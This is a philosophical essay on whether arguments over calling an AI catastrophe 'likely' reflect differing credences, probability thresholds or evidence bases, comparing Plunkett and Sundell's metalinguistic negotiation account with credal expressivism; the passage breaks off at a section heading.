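# Metalinguistic negotiation as an account of disputes over calling catastrophic risks "likely"

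## What people disagree about when they call a catastrophe "likely"

A metalinguistic negotiation is a dispute in which speakers use a word in competing ways to advocate competing views of how people should use it. Plunkett and Sundell named the phenomenon in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). They wanted to explain arguments over words such as "good" and "right", whose meaning partly involves what one should do, think or feel. They also held that their reasoning has implications outside ethics, including for epistemic modality, the study of words such as "might". Extending the idea to "likely", and to disputes over catastrophic risk in particular, is an adaptation of their theory. Expressivists about probability talk have a rival account, in which people who argue over whether something is likely are voicing conflicting degrees of belief.

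Suppose Ana says, "An AI catastrophe within ten years is likely," and Ben replies, "No, it isn't." Two people could have this exchange even if they put the chance of catastrophe at exactly the same figure. Most listeners would conclude that Ana expects a disaster and Ben does not. They may be right, but they could not tell from the words alone whether Ana and Ben disagree about the chance.

### Four sources of the dispute

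The obvious possibility is that Ana and Ben have different credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain and no rain tomorrow are equally probable has a credence of 0.5, or 50%, in rain. The credences that people report on AI vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, including 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" gave 0.1% and a "concerned" group gave 25%.

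They may instead have different thresholds, meaning the probability above which each counts an outcome as "likely". A speaker with a threshold of 50% calls rain likely at a 60% chance but not at 40%, while someone planning a picnic might call it likely from 30%. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that people vary widely in how they interpret the same verbal probabilities, and that expert panels and the public use mismatched vocabulary. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the interpretations depend on context, expertise and prior beliefs. One reader of an article by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, complained that it did not separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". The reader had answered the question about what is likely, "often said no", and thought that an argument citing a 5% risk was clearly not meant to show that catastrophe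 was likely, which puts 5% well below that reader's threshold.

Ana and Ben may also use "likely" relative to different evidence bases, where an evidence base is the body of evidence a speaker's probability word is relative to. One doctor says that a lump is probably harmless, going by the patient's age, and a colleague says that it probably isn't, going by the scan. Both can be right, since they are speaking relative to different evidence. People who have read all the same material can still differ in this way if they tie "likely" to different parts of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps they have lower credences because they have met fewer of the arguments, or perhaps they never read the arguments because they were not worried.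 Either way, the difference is in their credences, which is separate from a difference in evidence base.

Lastly, the two may have different outcomes or time spans in mind. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, some people mean human extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many experts give no time frame. Suppose that a catastrophe has a constant 1% chance of happening each year. Its chance of happening is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, within ten years and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, within a century. Two speakers who agree on these figures and call anything above 50% "likely" will still contradict each other if one is thinking of the decade and the other of the century.

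### Three cases

Asking "Which catastrophe, and by when?" usually reveals whether two people have different outcomes or time spans in mind. The three cases below therefore all concern an AI catastrophe within ten years, and vary credence, the threshold for "likely" and the evidence base. In each case, Ana says the catastrophe is likely and Ben denies it.

| Case | Ana's credence | Ben's credence | Ana's threshold | Ben's threshold | Evidence base for "likely" |
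|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 50% | The same for both |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 50% | The same for both |
| 3(a) | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | Ana: expert arguments (60%). Ben: record of past technologies (1%) |
| 3(b) | 60% | 1% | 50% | 50% | As in 3(a) |

In Case 1, Ana and Ben have considered the same evidence, and each gives the catastrophe a credence of 10%. Ana thinks a 10% chance of disaster deserves the word "likely", and her threshold is 5%. Ben reserves the word for things that will happen more often than not, so his threshold is 50%. If someone asked them for a percentage, they would give the same answer and might be surprised that they agree.

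Most listeners assume Case 2, in which Ana and Ben both use a threshold of 50% for "likely", but Ana's credence is 60% and Ben's is 10%. Asking them for percentages immediately shows where they disagree.

In the less familiar Case 3, Ana and Ben both use a threshold of 50% and agree on what each part of the evidence supports: the arguments of experts, taken alone, support 60%, and the record of past technologies, taken alone, supports 1%. Ana ties "likely" to the expert arguments, perhaps because she thinks a warning should report the state of the technical case. Ben ties it to the record, perhaps because he thinks only a record justifies the word. In version (a) both have an overall credence of 10%, as they would if each averaged the two figures with a weight of about 15% on the experts (0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 1% ≈ 10%). Asking them for percentages or thresholds would reveal no difference,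 so one has to ask which evidence each of them ties "likely" to. In version (b) each adopts the figure from their preferred evidence, so Ana's credence is 60% and Ben's is 1%. Anyone who collected only their percentages would mistake this for Case 2.

Real people seem to disagree over kinds of evidence. Lohn reports that in the study with the 250-fold gap, the concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics thought sweeping change tends to be slow, and doubted that such arguments were much use. Since the two groups also gave very different probabilities, they resemble version (b) more than version (a).

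Real disputes match these cases only in part. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yann LeCun, an optimist, appealed to a history in which countermeasures follow every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy argued that an existential risk allows no second chance. They disagree partly about whether the historical pattern applies to risks from which nobody recovers, whereas Ana and Ben already agree on what the record supports. The cases are also simplified, since hardly anyone has an exact credence, let alone an exact threshold, and a real dispute may involve several of the differences at once.

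### "Likely", "tall" and "plausible"

Thresholds can differ because "likely" is gradable, meaning it can apply to a greater or lesser degree. Linguists test for this by adding words of degree. "Very tall" and "too tall" are good English, while "very dead" and "deader" are odd, and "likely" behaves like "tall". In Klecha's corpus search in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, 18% of the uses of "likely" were comparative ("more likely"), against 9% for the gradable adjectives in the sample as a whole and 0.18% for "possible".

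The linguist Daniel Lassiter, whose analysis Klecha discusses, puts "possible", "likely" and "certain" on one scale of probability. An outcome is "possible" if its probability is above 0, "certain" if its probability is 1, and "likely" if its probability is at least s, a standard that the context supplies. Klecha objects that "possible" is not gradable at all and that "likely" behaves as though its scale had no endpoints, since a cup can be "completely full" or "half full", but "completely likely" and "half likely" sound wrong. Klecha works with a principle from the linguist Christopher Kennedy, on which the standard for a word whose scale has a top is that top ("full" means completely full), while a word on an open scale, such as "tall", gets its standard from the context. Both Lassiter and Klecha therefore let the standard for "likely" vary with context, which is all that Case 1 requires.

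"Likely" is also vague, again like "tall", because no particular probability separates likely events from unlikely ones. The standard shifts with the subject. A man who is tall for an academic may be short for a basketball player, and a 10% chance is small for rain but enormous for a plane crash. The standard also shifts with the alternatives. *Talking about probability* (2015) describes a well-attested effect in which whether people call an event likely depends partly on how many other outcomes they have in view. A horse with a 30% chance may seem a likely winner in a field of eight but an unlikely one against a single rival. For the same reason, a person who compares catastrophe with "no catastrophe" may judge differently from one who has a dozen futures in mind.

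"Plausible" is looser still. A speaker may use it as a weaker "likely", with a probability threshold of a few per cent. But it can also mean that nothing rules out the outcome, and Lohn makes this second sense precise with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

- The probability of rolling a star, estimated from the sides you have seen, is 1/3.
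- The evidence that positively supports a star covers one side of the six, so the strength of the case for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6.
- The evidence rules out only the two blank sides, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

The gap between probability and Plausibility widens as ignorance increases. If the evidence for catastrophe has a weight of 0.001, the evidence against it 0.003, and ignorance the remaining 0.996, then the probability on Lohn's method is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003), or 25%, while the Plausibility is 0.997. Someone with a threshold of 50% could say without contradiction that this catastrophe is almost perfectly plausible but not likely. However, Lohn is recommending a technical vocabulary, not reporting how people talk.

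In ordinary speech, "plausible" often means that a possibility should not be dismissed and deserves attention or planning, which no number captures. Two people could agree on every figure in the die example and still argue about whether an outcome is plausible in this sense. Used this way, "plausible" is closer than "likely" to the evaluative words that Plunkett and Sundell mainly had in mind. Confusing what can happen with how probable it is also causes practical problems. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, the International Agency for Research on Cancer caused widespread alarm when it classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen in 2015, largely because the announcement did not make clear that the classification concerned whether an agent can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk.

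### Disputes, disagreements and merely verbal disputes

Ana and Ben are having at least a dispute, which is a linguistic exchange that appears to express a disagreement. A disagreement is a conflict between what two people accept, whether or not they voice it. Plunkett and Sundell say that two people disagree when one cannot rationally combine what the first accepts with what the second accepts, and they allow the conflict to be between plans or desires as well as beliefs. Their example of a disagreement without a dispute is David Lewis and Hegel, who held opposed views of philosophical method and lived more than a century apart. Likewise, a forecaster in Lima with a credence of 60% in a catastrophe and one in Oslo with a credence of 10% in the same catastrophe disagree even if they never communicate.

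People can also have a dispute without disagreeing about the matter at hand. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, retells William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. Bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. This is a merely verbal dispute, one that ends once the speakers see that they mean different things by a word.

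Whether Case 1 is merely verbal depends on what happens after Ana and Ben compare thresholds. If Ben agrees that the catastrophe is likely in the sense of "more than 5%", the dispute was merely verbal. But he may say that nobody should call a 10% chance likely, because the public will panic, and Ana may answer that anything milder will leave the public complacent. They would then understand each other and still disagree. Chalmers accepts that some disputes over words are important for this kind of reason. For example, whether an act counts as "torture" can change people's attitude to it, whatever distinctions a philosopher draws. Plunkett and Sundell give the example of two cooks who agree on how a chili tastes but disagree over whether it is "spicy". If they agree to call it spicy, nobody will add more spice. The AI Impacts reader thought that the choice between "possible" and "likely" also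 mattered a lot, since people work hard on a credible but unlikely threat and take drastic measures against a near certainty.

A dispute can be verbal even when both speakers mean the same thing by the disputed word. Chalmers imagines that "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know, as some philosophers of vagueness believe, and that two people who agree on a man's height argue about whether he is tall. They may mean the same thing by "tall" while one of them is wrong about where the boundary lies. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal in a broad sense, because it arises wholly from a disagreement about the word. The same could be true of Ana and Ben in Case 1 if English fixed a single threshold for "likely" and one of them was wrong about it.

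### Two explanations

On the metalinguistic explanation, Ana and Ben are negotiating how to use "likely". Each advocates a way of using the word by using it that way, whether the issue is the threshold or the evidence base. Both may be saying something true by their own standards, but they disagree about which standards to adopt.

On the expressivist explanation, "it is likely that p" expresses a state of credence and does not describe a fact about probability. Ana expresses a high credence and Ben a low one, and they disagree because nobody could coherently hold both at once.

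The metalinguistic explanation fits Case 1 best and the expressivist explanation fits Case 2 best, and they call for different remedies. If Ana and Ben are negotiating over a word, they need to agree on its use, by fixing a threshold, saying which evidence they have in mind, or replacing the word with a number. New evidence about AI would not help, since in Case 1 it could raise both credences from 10% to 20% without resolving the dispute. If they are expressing different credences, a shared definition would only make the difference easier to see, but evidence about the world could change those credences. Koçak and colleagues make the same general distinction between forecasts, which can change as evidence accumulates, and differences over definitions and values, which call for translation, reframing or negotiation.

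Their data suggest that evidence about the world is usually what would resolve debates over existential risk. Using language models to extract the premises behind each conclusion, they found 7,526 pairs of conflicting optimistic and pessimistic arguments. They then looked for the root divergences, the conflicts that would remain even if the others were resolved. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, 11% values and 4% definitions. Few of these speakers, then, resemble Ana and Ben in Case 1. However, the method may undercount disputes about words. Speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, and although the models try to fill such gaps, they have little evidence to infer one from when a podcast guest never mentions a threshold for "likely". Lohn suspects that imprecise terminology explains part of the spread in estimates of AI risk. He shows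 that the skeptics and the concerned group could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, with probabilities 250 times apart, but nobody asked either group the questions that would settle whether they did.

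## The proposal that speakers are negotiating how to use "likely"

Plunkett and Sundell built their theory in reply to an argument about moral words. The argument's best-known example comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952), in which a missionary lands on an island of cannibals. The missionary and the islanders both use "good" to praise people, but the islanders praise people who are bold and collect many scalps, while the missionary praises the meek. (Plunkett and Sundell retell the story because it was influential, and reject its stereotype.) If an islander says that collecting scalps is good and the missionary says that it isn't, they seem to disagree. Yet if "good" meant "rich in scalps" to one and "peaceful" to the other, both could be right about different things. Hare concluded that they must mean the same by "good", and that its meaning lies in the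 attitude people use it to express.

The argument has three steps:

1. Two people's exchange expresses a genuine disagreement.
2. So what they literally say must conflict.
3. So they must mean the same thing by their words.

Philosophers and linguists have made this argument about many words. Peter Lasersohn applied it to "fun". If "roller coasters are fun" meant only "roller coasters are fun for me", a friend who replied "No, they're not" would not be contradicting the speaker. Applied to "likely", the argument would be that Ana and Ben must share a threshold and an evidence base because they disagree, so any theory that lets these vary between speakers is wrong. Plunkett and Sundell do not discuss "likely", and mention epistemic modality only as another field where the argument appears.

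They reply that step 2 does not follow from step 1. They call a dispute canonical when the literal contents of the two utterances conflict. At first they define conflict only for propositions, which conflict when one entails that the other is false. To be fair to expressivists, they then widen the definition to cover plans and desires, which conflict when carrying out or satisfying one rules out carrying out or satisfying the other. An expressivist about probability talk could add credences to the list, and would then count Ana and Ben's exchange in Case 2 as canonical.

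Under the principle that Plunkett and Sundell call "Disagreement Requires Conflict in Content", the conflict must be in what people accept, not in what they utter. The principle therefore allows people to disagree however they convey the conflict, and even if they never convey it.

In Plunkett and Sundell's first example, one speaker says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom," and another replies, "No, there are two." On a standard analysis, "one" literally means "at least one". "Exactly one" is an implicature, which listeners infer because a speaker who knew of more protons would have mentioned them. Helium has two protons, so both speakers have literally said something true. They still disagree, because the first believes that there is exactly one. Linguists dispute this analysis of number words, so Plunkett and Sundell add a second example. One person says that Sally "was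 able to solve the last problem on the test", implying that she solved it, and another objects that she chose to quit before she got there. Both statements can be literally true, but the speakers still disagree about whether she solved the problem.

These examples show that two people can disagree without either saying something false. They do not show that people can disagree while meaning different things by a word, since the helium speakers mean the same thing by "one".

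### Describing a standard and negotiating one

To show that, Plunkett and Sundell start from an example by the linguist Chris Barker. You are at a party in a foreign country, and the physicist Richard Feynman is standing in plain view. You ask a local what counts as tall there, and they answer, "Well, around here, Feynman is tall." You can already see Feynman's height, so you learn only that the local standard for "tall" is no higher than his height. Barker calls this a metalinguistic use, because the speaker uses "tall" to convey how people there use the word.

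Suppose another local guest says, "No, Feynman is not tall." Plunkett and Sundell think the two locals disagree about a fact, namely which standard for "tall" their community uses. The locals could settle this by observing how their neighbours talk.

The dispute between the two cooks, Oscar and Callie, over whether their chili is spicy is different because no standard for "spicy" was in force in the kitchen before they spoke, so neither is reporting one. According to Plunkett and Sundell, each says something true by a threshold of their own and, by speaking that way, advocates that threshold. Oscar accepts that they should use "spicy" so that it applies to this chili, and Callie accepts that they should not. If they had said so outright, everyone would agree that they were contradicting each other, and they still disagree when they convey these views indirectly.

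A third example comes from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard callers on sports radio argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They all knew how fast the horse was and what it had won. But "athlete", unlike "spicy", has no threshold that varies from one conversation to the next. Plunkett and Sundell therefore take the callers to be negotiating the word's character, the philosopher David Kaplan's term for the meaning a word keeps across contexts. A word's content is what it picks out in a particular context. "I" always has the same character (it refers to whoever is speaking), but its content changes with the speaker. Oscar and Callie, by contrast with the callers, agree on the character of "spicy" and negotiate its content.

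### From "spicy" to "likely"

Because "likely" is gradable, the chili dispute is the natural model for Case 1. The adaptation needs a rule for when a sentence with "likely" is true, and linguists have supplied both halves of it. For the threshold, there is Lassiter's analysis, which *Talking about probability* also credits to Seth Yalcin. For the evidence, Silk (2014), in *Accommodation and Negotiation with Context-Sensitive Expressions*, explains that people interpret words such as "might" relative to a body of information. Sometimes the speaker names it, as in "In view of Sally's evidence, the butler might be the killer," and sometimes the hearer has to work it out. Together these give a rule:

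"It is likely that p" is true in a context if and only if P(p | E) > t.

Here E is the evidence base in that context, t is the threshold, and P(p | E) is the probability of p given that evidence. The rule is the character of "likely", and the context determines the content of a speaker's sentence by supplying E and t.

In Case 1, Ana and Ben share evidence on which the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Ana's sentence is true if that probability exceeds 5%, and Ben's is true if it does not exceed 50%, so both speak truly. Because the literal contents of their sentences are compatible, the dispute is not canonical. But Ana also advocates using "likely" for a 10% chance of catastrophe, and Ben advocates not using it that way. Nobody can consistently accept both of these positions.

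What Ana and Ben literally say is compatible only because Ana, who has the lower threshold, is the one who says "likely". If Ben called the catastrophe likely and Ana denied it, Ana would be saying that its probability does not exceed 5%, and Ben that it exceeds 50%. Those claims contradict each other, even though Ana and Ben mean different things by the word. Plunkett and Sundell similarly observe in a footnote that a man who is not tall for a philosopher cannot be tall for a basketball player.

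In Case 3(a), Ana and Ben use the same threshold but different evidence bases. Ana says that the probability of catastrophe given the expert arguments exceeds 50%, and she is right, since it is 60%. Ben denies that the probability given the record of past technologies exceeds 50%, and he is also right, since it is 1%. Ana and Ben each accept both figures, but they cannot both have their preferred evidence base for "likely".

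Both readings depend on a condition Barker built into his example, where everyone can see how tall Feynman is. If you know a speaker's threshold for "likely", you learn something about the probability when they use the word. If you know the probability they have in mind, you learn something about their threshold. If you know neither, you learn only that the probability exceeds the threshold. So if Ben has not heard Ana's figure, he will naturally take her to be making a forecast, and his "No" will be a reply to that forecast. The metalinguistic reading of Case 1 is most convincing when the two have compared percentages and keep arguing. Formal models, such as the one in Rudolph's *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), represent this by tracking speakers' linguistic commitments along with their beliefs about the world.

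Plunkett and Sundell allow that the setting of the conversation may fix the threshold and the evidence, whatever Ana and Ben intend, so that one of them is simply wrong. They claim only that if speakers do mean different things, one can still explain why they disagree. They add that anyone who lets standards vary between conversations will need the metalinguistic account to explain disputes between people in different conversations. Their example is "knows". Some philosophers think that a judge in court needs more evidence to "know" something than a person chatting in a bar. On the metalinguistic account, a judge who objects to the bar-goer's claim to know is objecting that the bar-goer's standards are too lax, not that the claim is false. This is the closest that Plunkett and Sundell come to Case 3(a), where Ben could grant that Ana is right about the expert arguments and still think it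 lax to say "likely" based on arguments alone.

Nobody seems to have developed a metalinguistic account of "likely" at length, and little has been written about such an account even for "might". Khoo's *Modal disagreements* lists five works that defend contextualism by arguing that some disagreements concern something other than what the speakers literally assert. By Khoo's count, only two of them deal with epistemic modals, and Plunkett and Sundell's is not one of them. Khoo's own account concerns "might" but does not treat the dispute as one about words. On this account, an investigator who says that a mobster "might be dead" proposes that nobody take it for granted that the mobster is alive. A colleague who knows that the mobster faked his death says "No" to reject that proposal, and need not think that the investigator said anything false.

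Silk comes closer, starting from a puzzle for contextualism about "might" and "may". Bert says that the test may be on Monday, and Alice replies that it can't be, since the teacher never gives tests right after the weekend. If Bert is describing only his own information, he is entitled to say this, but Alice is not contradicting him. If he is describing what he and Alice know between them, she is contradicting him, but he wasn't entitled to say it, since he doesn't know what she knows.

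Silk answers by looking at disputes over ordinary phrases. Before American women won the vote, a man boasts, "Everyone can vote," and a woman replies, "No, not everyone can vote. I still can't." His claim is true of the people he has in mind, but by speaking as if only they mattered, he implicitly proposes to leave women out, and she implicitly refuses. Similarly, Ana speaks as if only the expert arguments mattered, and Ben speaks as if only the record did.

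Silk points out a limit to the parallel between "might" and words like "everyone". When two people have different groups in mind with "everyone", they usually just talk past each other, but when they clash over "might", they usually disagree. A theory of "might" should explain this difference, and so should a theory of "likely". Silk's later book, *Discourse Contextualism*, tries to explain it for epistemic modals, arguing that speakers use such words to coordinate their attitudes and to negotiate how the context should develop.

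Fitts's *Relevance in Epistemic Modal Disagreement* distinguishes two sources of information that such words can draw on, a person's own state of knowledge and a source outside the person. On this distinction, Ana and Ben in Case 3(a) both use "likely" to draw on an outside source, rather than to express an overall state of mind, but they choose different sources.

### Why anyone would argue about a label

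The label "spicy" affects what Oscar and Callie do next, but as Plunkett and Sundell emphasise, this effect need not be part of the word's meaning. It may come from how people in kitchens behave. Similarly, when officials argued about whether waterboarding was "torture", the United Nations definition covered severe suffering, while a US Justice Department definition required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting loss of a major body function. The dispute was partly about how severe the suffering had to be, and the treatment of prisoners depended on the answer.

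Suppose Ana and Ben sit on a city's emergency committee, which writes a plan for every disaster on its list of "likely" events. If the committee calls an AI catastrophe likely, it will assign staff and money to it. Ben thinks the money would do more good if spent on flood defences, so he has reason to resist the label even though he and Ana agree that the probability of a catastrophe is 10%.

Plunkett and Sundell would distinguish the topic of an argument from the reason for having it, so Ana and Ben's argument can be motivated by money without being about money. Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together, but the argument is still about Subarus. Likewise, Ana and Ben argue about how to use "likely" because they differ over what the city should do. One can test this reading by supposing that the committee instead voted on each plan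 by its cost and its percentage. Ana and Ben would then have much less reason to care about the word, though they might still argue about floods.

People may also have good reason not to replace the word with a number. Plunkett and Sundell say that participants in a seminar mainly want to get clear about what is at issue, so a paraphrase helps. In a political debate, a speaker wants to move an audience that already has feelings about the word, so a paraphrase gives up an advantage. Ana could say "10%" on the radio without losing accuracy, but fewer listeners might be alarmed.

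The account must also cover people who never talk to each other. Plunkett and Sundell discuss an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose people apply "morally right" to different actions than people on Earth do. They suggest that the two peoples disagree, even before they meet, about which concept should guide how everyone treats others. Two emergency planners in different countries could disagree about "likely" in this way if each had a view about when any government should start preparing. If each cared only about the wording of their own city's list, they would have nothing to disagree about on the metalinguistic account.

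### What would make one use better than another

A negotiation over a word can have better and worse outcomes. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a biologist and a chef who argue, in a biology class, about whether a tomato is a fruit. Each is right by their own definition. The chef's definition suits cooking, but the biologist's is better in the classroom because it groups things that belong together in nature. Plunkett and Sundell do not discuss what would make one use of "likely" better than another, but Ana and Ben could each defend their use in a similar way, by asking what the word is for.

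Ana can argue that people use "likely" to decide when to act, and that they should act at lower probabilities when the harm is graver. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that otherwise has probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p × L > C, or p > C/L. If the loss is twice the cost, this threshold is 50%, which is Ben's. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5%, which is Ana's. But the threshold keeps falling as the loss grows. For a loss a million times the cost, it would be one in a million, and the committee would have to put almost every disaster anyone could describe on its "likely" list.

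Ben can argue that a fixed threshold lets listeners know what probability "likely" conveys. If a briefing calls both a storm and a reactor accident "likely", using a threshold of 50% for the storm and 1% for the accident, a reader who doesn't know the thresholds differ will think the accident far more probable than it is. The reader may also count the accident's harm twice, once through the label and again when deciding what to do. A fixed threshold makes forecasters easier to check too, since the events they call likely should happen more than half the time.

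Ana might answer that none of this helps if people hear "unlikely" and stop listening. Ben could then propose "unlikely, but worth preparing for". Whether that phrase would work depends on how audiences respond to it, and neither Ana nor Ben can find that out by thinking about what "likely" ought to mean.

The reasons for choosing an evidence base are different. In Case 3(a), Ana can say that past technologies are a poor guide to one that differs from all of them, and that the record could never include a technology that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. This second point is weaker for catastrophes that leave survivors, who would have recorded them. Ben can say that anyone can check the record, while long arguments are fragile because small mistakes about each step add up. If an argument has five steps, each 90% probable given the ones before, its conclusion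 is only about 59% probable (0.9⁵). If the true figure for each step is 80%, the conclusion drops to about 33%.

If Ana and Ben instead tied "likely" to everything they know, both would give the catastrophe a probability of 10%, and with a threshold of 50% both would say that it is not likely. Ben would still reach his original verdict, but no longer for his original reason. People normally do best to decide on all the evidence they have, so anyone who wants "likely" to depend on only part of it needs to explain why.

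One attempt to meet that burden appeals to the "inside view". People who discuss AI risk often distinguish the probability they reach by their own reasoning from their overall judgement, which also allows for mistakes in that reasoning and for what other people think. Ana might say that catastrophe is 60% likely on her inside view and 10% likely overall. Reporting the inside view can help a group. Suppose one analyst studies a question and arrives at 60%, and four colleagues who haven't studied it defer to that analyst. If all five report their overall judgements, the group hears 60% five times, although only one person has studied the question.

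An inside-view figure often lacks a clear meaning. An engineer may call a bridge unlikely to collapse after calculating that it will stand. The calculation contains no probabilities, so the doubt must come from outside it, from the possibility that the engineer overlooked something. If the figure is an average over several models, someone has to choose the models and their weights, and doing that carefully already involves most of what goes into an overall judgement.

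The figure has a clear meaning if it is conditional. Ana may think that there is a 15% chance that the expert arguments are sound, that catastrophe is 60% probable if they are, and that it is 1% probable if they are not. Her overall credence is then about 10%, as in Case 3(a). She could say, "Catastrophe is likely if the arguments are sound," and Ben could agree without changing his mind about anything. Their remaining disagreement would be about whether she may drop the "if". The best reason to keep it is that most people who hear an unqualified "likely" will assume that the speaker expects the event to happen, and Ana does not expect a catastrophe.

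### In a drafting meeting and on the radio

Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, describe how these negotiations vary in the speakers' motives, the audience, the range of situations for which speakers propose a usage, and the kind of "should" they have in mind.

If Ana and Ben were drafting a risk report together, they would be like two restaurant owners deciding which dishes to call "spicy" on their menu. Each would want a wording that both could accept, and they would expect to find one. In a televised debate they would be more like the callers arguing about Secretariat, who address the listeners and have little hope of persuading each other. Their motives may also be less creditable. Among the motives Plunkett and Sundell list are showing that one belongs to a group, intimidating an opponent, and pushing a view about what people ought to do while avoiding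 responsibility for stating it. A campaigner could use "likely" to press for drastic laws and, when challenged, say "I only meant 10%". An industry lobbyist could say "not likely" so that the audience hears "not worth worrying about". Both would still be engaged in metalinguistic negotiation, because Plunkett and Sundell do not require good faith.

They use the word "walkable" to show that speakers can want a usage to apply more or less widely. An estate agent and a couple looking for a house may settle what it means for that couple without expecting anyone else to follow. Two agents writing their firm's website want the same usage across the firm. Political theorists who argue about "democracy" may hope to change how everybody talks. Ben might accept a 5% threshold for "likely" on the committee's own list, where every member knows the rule, but oppose it in a newspaper. He and Ana could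 then agree about the committee's wording and still disagree about public language.

Plunkett and Sundell also distinguish proposals about where to set a threshold from more radical ones. People who agree that "rich" measures money can still differ over how much money makes a person rich, but someone who wants it to measure emotional fulfilment is proposing a new meaning. In Case 1, Ana and Ben agree that "likely" measures probability. Someone who wanted it to measure probability multiplied by harm would be proposing to change its character, and would be more like the radio callers than the cooks.

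The biggest problem for the metalinguistic reading is specifying the kind of "should" involved. Ana may mean that people morally should use "likely" in whatever way saves the most lives, while Ben may mean that they should use it in whatever way conveys the most information. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that speakers with such different standards in mind may not disagree at all. Ana can grant that a fixed 50% threshold is more informative, and Ben can grant that a 5% threshold would lead more people to prepare. They disagree only if they also have conflicting views about how people should use the word once they have weighed lives against information.

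## The expressivist explanation that speakers voice conflicting degrees of belief

Expressivists about probability talk can explain an argument between Ana and Ben without mentioning their views about words. On this account, Ana expresses her degree of belief when she says "An AI catastrophe within ten years is likely", and Ben expresses his when he replies "No, it isn't."

### Voicing a credence and reporting one

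Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, explains the idea with an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who holds a similar view of moral language. When Cleopatra says, "Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's," she expresses a belief, but she is talking about ships, not about her beliefs. If she says, "Antony's fleet probably outnumbers the enemy's," then according to the view Yalcin calls credal expressivism, she expresses a credence above one-half and is still talking about ships. A listener can infer something about her credence, but she has not made a statement about it.

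The distinction between expressing and reporting a credence matters because two people's reports of their own credences do not contradict each other. If Ana said only that her credence was 60%, and Ben said only that his was 10%, both could be telling the truth, and Ben's "No" would make little sense.

Yalcin uses a dilemma from the philosopher Huw Price to argue that "likely" and "probably" do not describe what some body of evidence supports. If "It will probably snow" describes the speaker's own evidence, someone who disagrees may still grant that this evidence points to snow, so the disagreement must be about something else. Suppose instead that such sentences describe all the evidence anyone could obtain. A surgeon tells a patient that the operation has probably been successful, and adds that tests could settle the matter but are painful and expensive. The surgeon does not know what the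 tests would show, and so could not sensibly make a claim about all the obtainable evidence. Any body of evidence between these two would also include evidence the speaker lacks. The expressivist avoids the dilemma by saying that the surgeon voices a credence based on what the surgeon knows, and that a colleague who has seen the test results can answer with a different one.

Yalcin's other main argument concerns suppositions. "Suppose it's raining and I don't know it's raining" makes sense, but "Suppose it's raining and it probably isn't raining" seems not to. If "probably" described somebody's evidence, both should be easy to suppose, since evidence can be misleading. If "probably" expresses a credence, following the second request would mean taking rain for granted while also giving it a low probability, which is incoherent.

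This argument is weaker for forecasts than for claims about the current weather. Emergency planners often say "Suppose the unlikely happens," and people understand them. An expressivist could answer that the planners are using "unlikely" to describe how things look now, before the supposition, but that concedes that the word is sometimes descriptive. Perl (2017), in *Shifty Contextualism About Epistemics*, also offers a contextualist theory that accounts for Yalcin's examples, so expressivism is not the only explanation of them.

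### Sentences as sets of credence functions

To say exactly when two such sentences conflict, expressivists need something to play the part that propositions play elsewhere. A credence function assigns a credence to each claim a person has a view about, and obeys the laws of probability, so anyone who gives a catastrophe 10% must give its absence 90%. With a threshold t, the two sentences have these contents:

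- "It is likely that p" has as its content the set of credence functions c for which c(p) > t.
- "It is not likely that p" has as its content the set for which c(p) ≤ t.

A person accepts a sentence when their credence function is in its set. Yalcin uses a threshold of one-half for "probably". Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, also takes sets of probability functions as the meanings of sentences, and Swanson (2016), in *The application of constraint semantics to the language of subjective uncertainty*, uses constraints on credences. The differences between their theories do not affect the case of Ana and Ben.

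The inequality resembles the contextualist rule, P(p | E) > t, but P measures how strongly a body of evidence supports p, whereas c measures how strongly a person believes p. In *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, a commentary on a later book by Moss, MacFarlane (2019) explains that, on Moss's view, a person who has a high credence in snow thereby believes that snow is likely, and needs no further belief about objective chances, past frequencies, the evidence or anyone's opinions.

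On the expressivist account, calling a catastrophe "likely" expresses a credence within a broad range. If the threshold is 50%, people with credences of 51% and 95% both accept that a catastrophe is likely, while people with credences of 49% and 51% disagree about it. Whether two people disagree over "likely" is therefore a poor guide to how far apart their credences are.

### Case 2, where the credences differ

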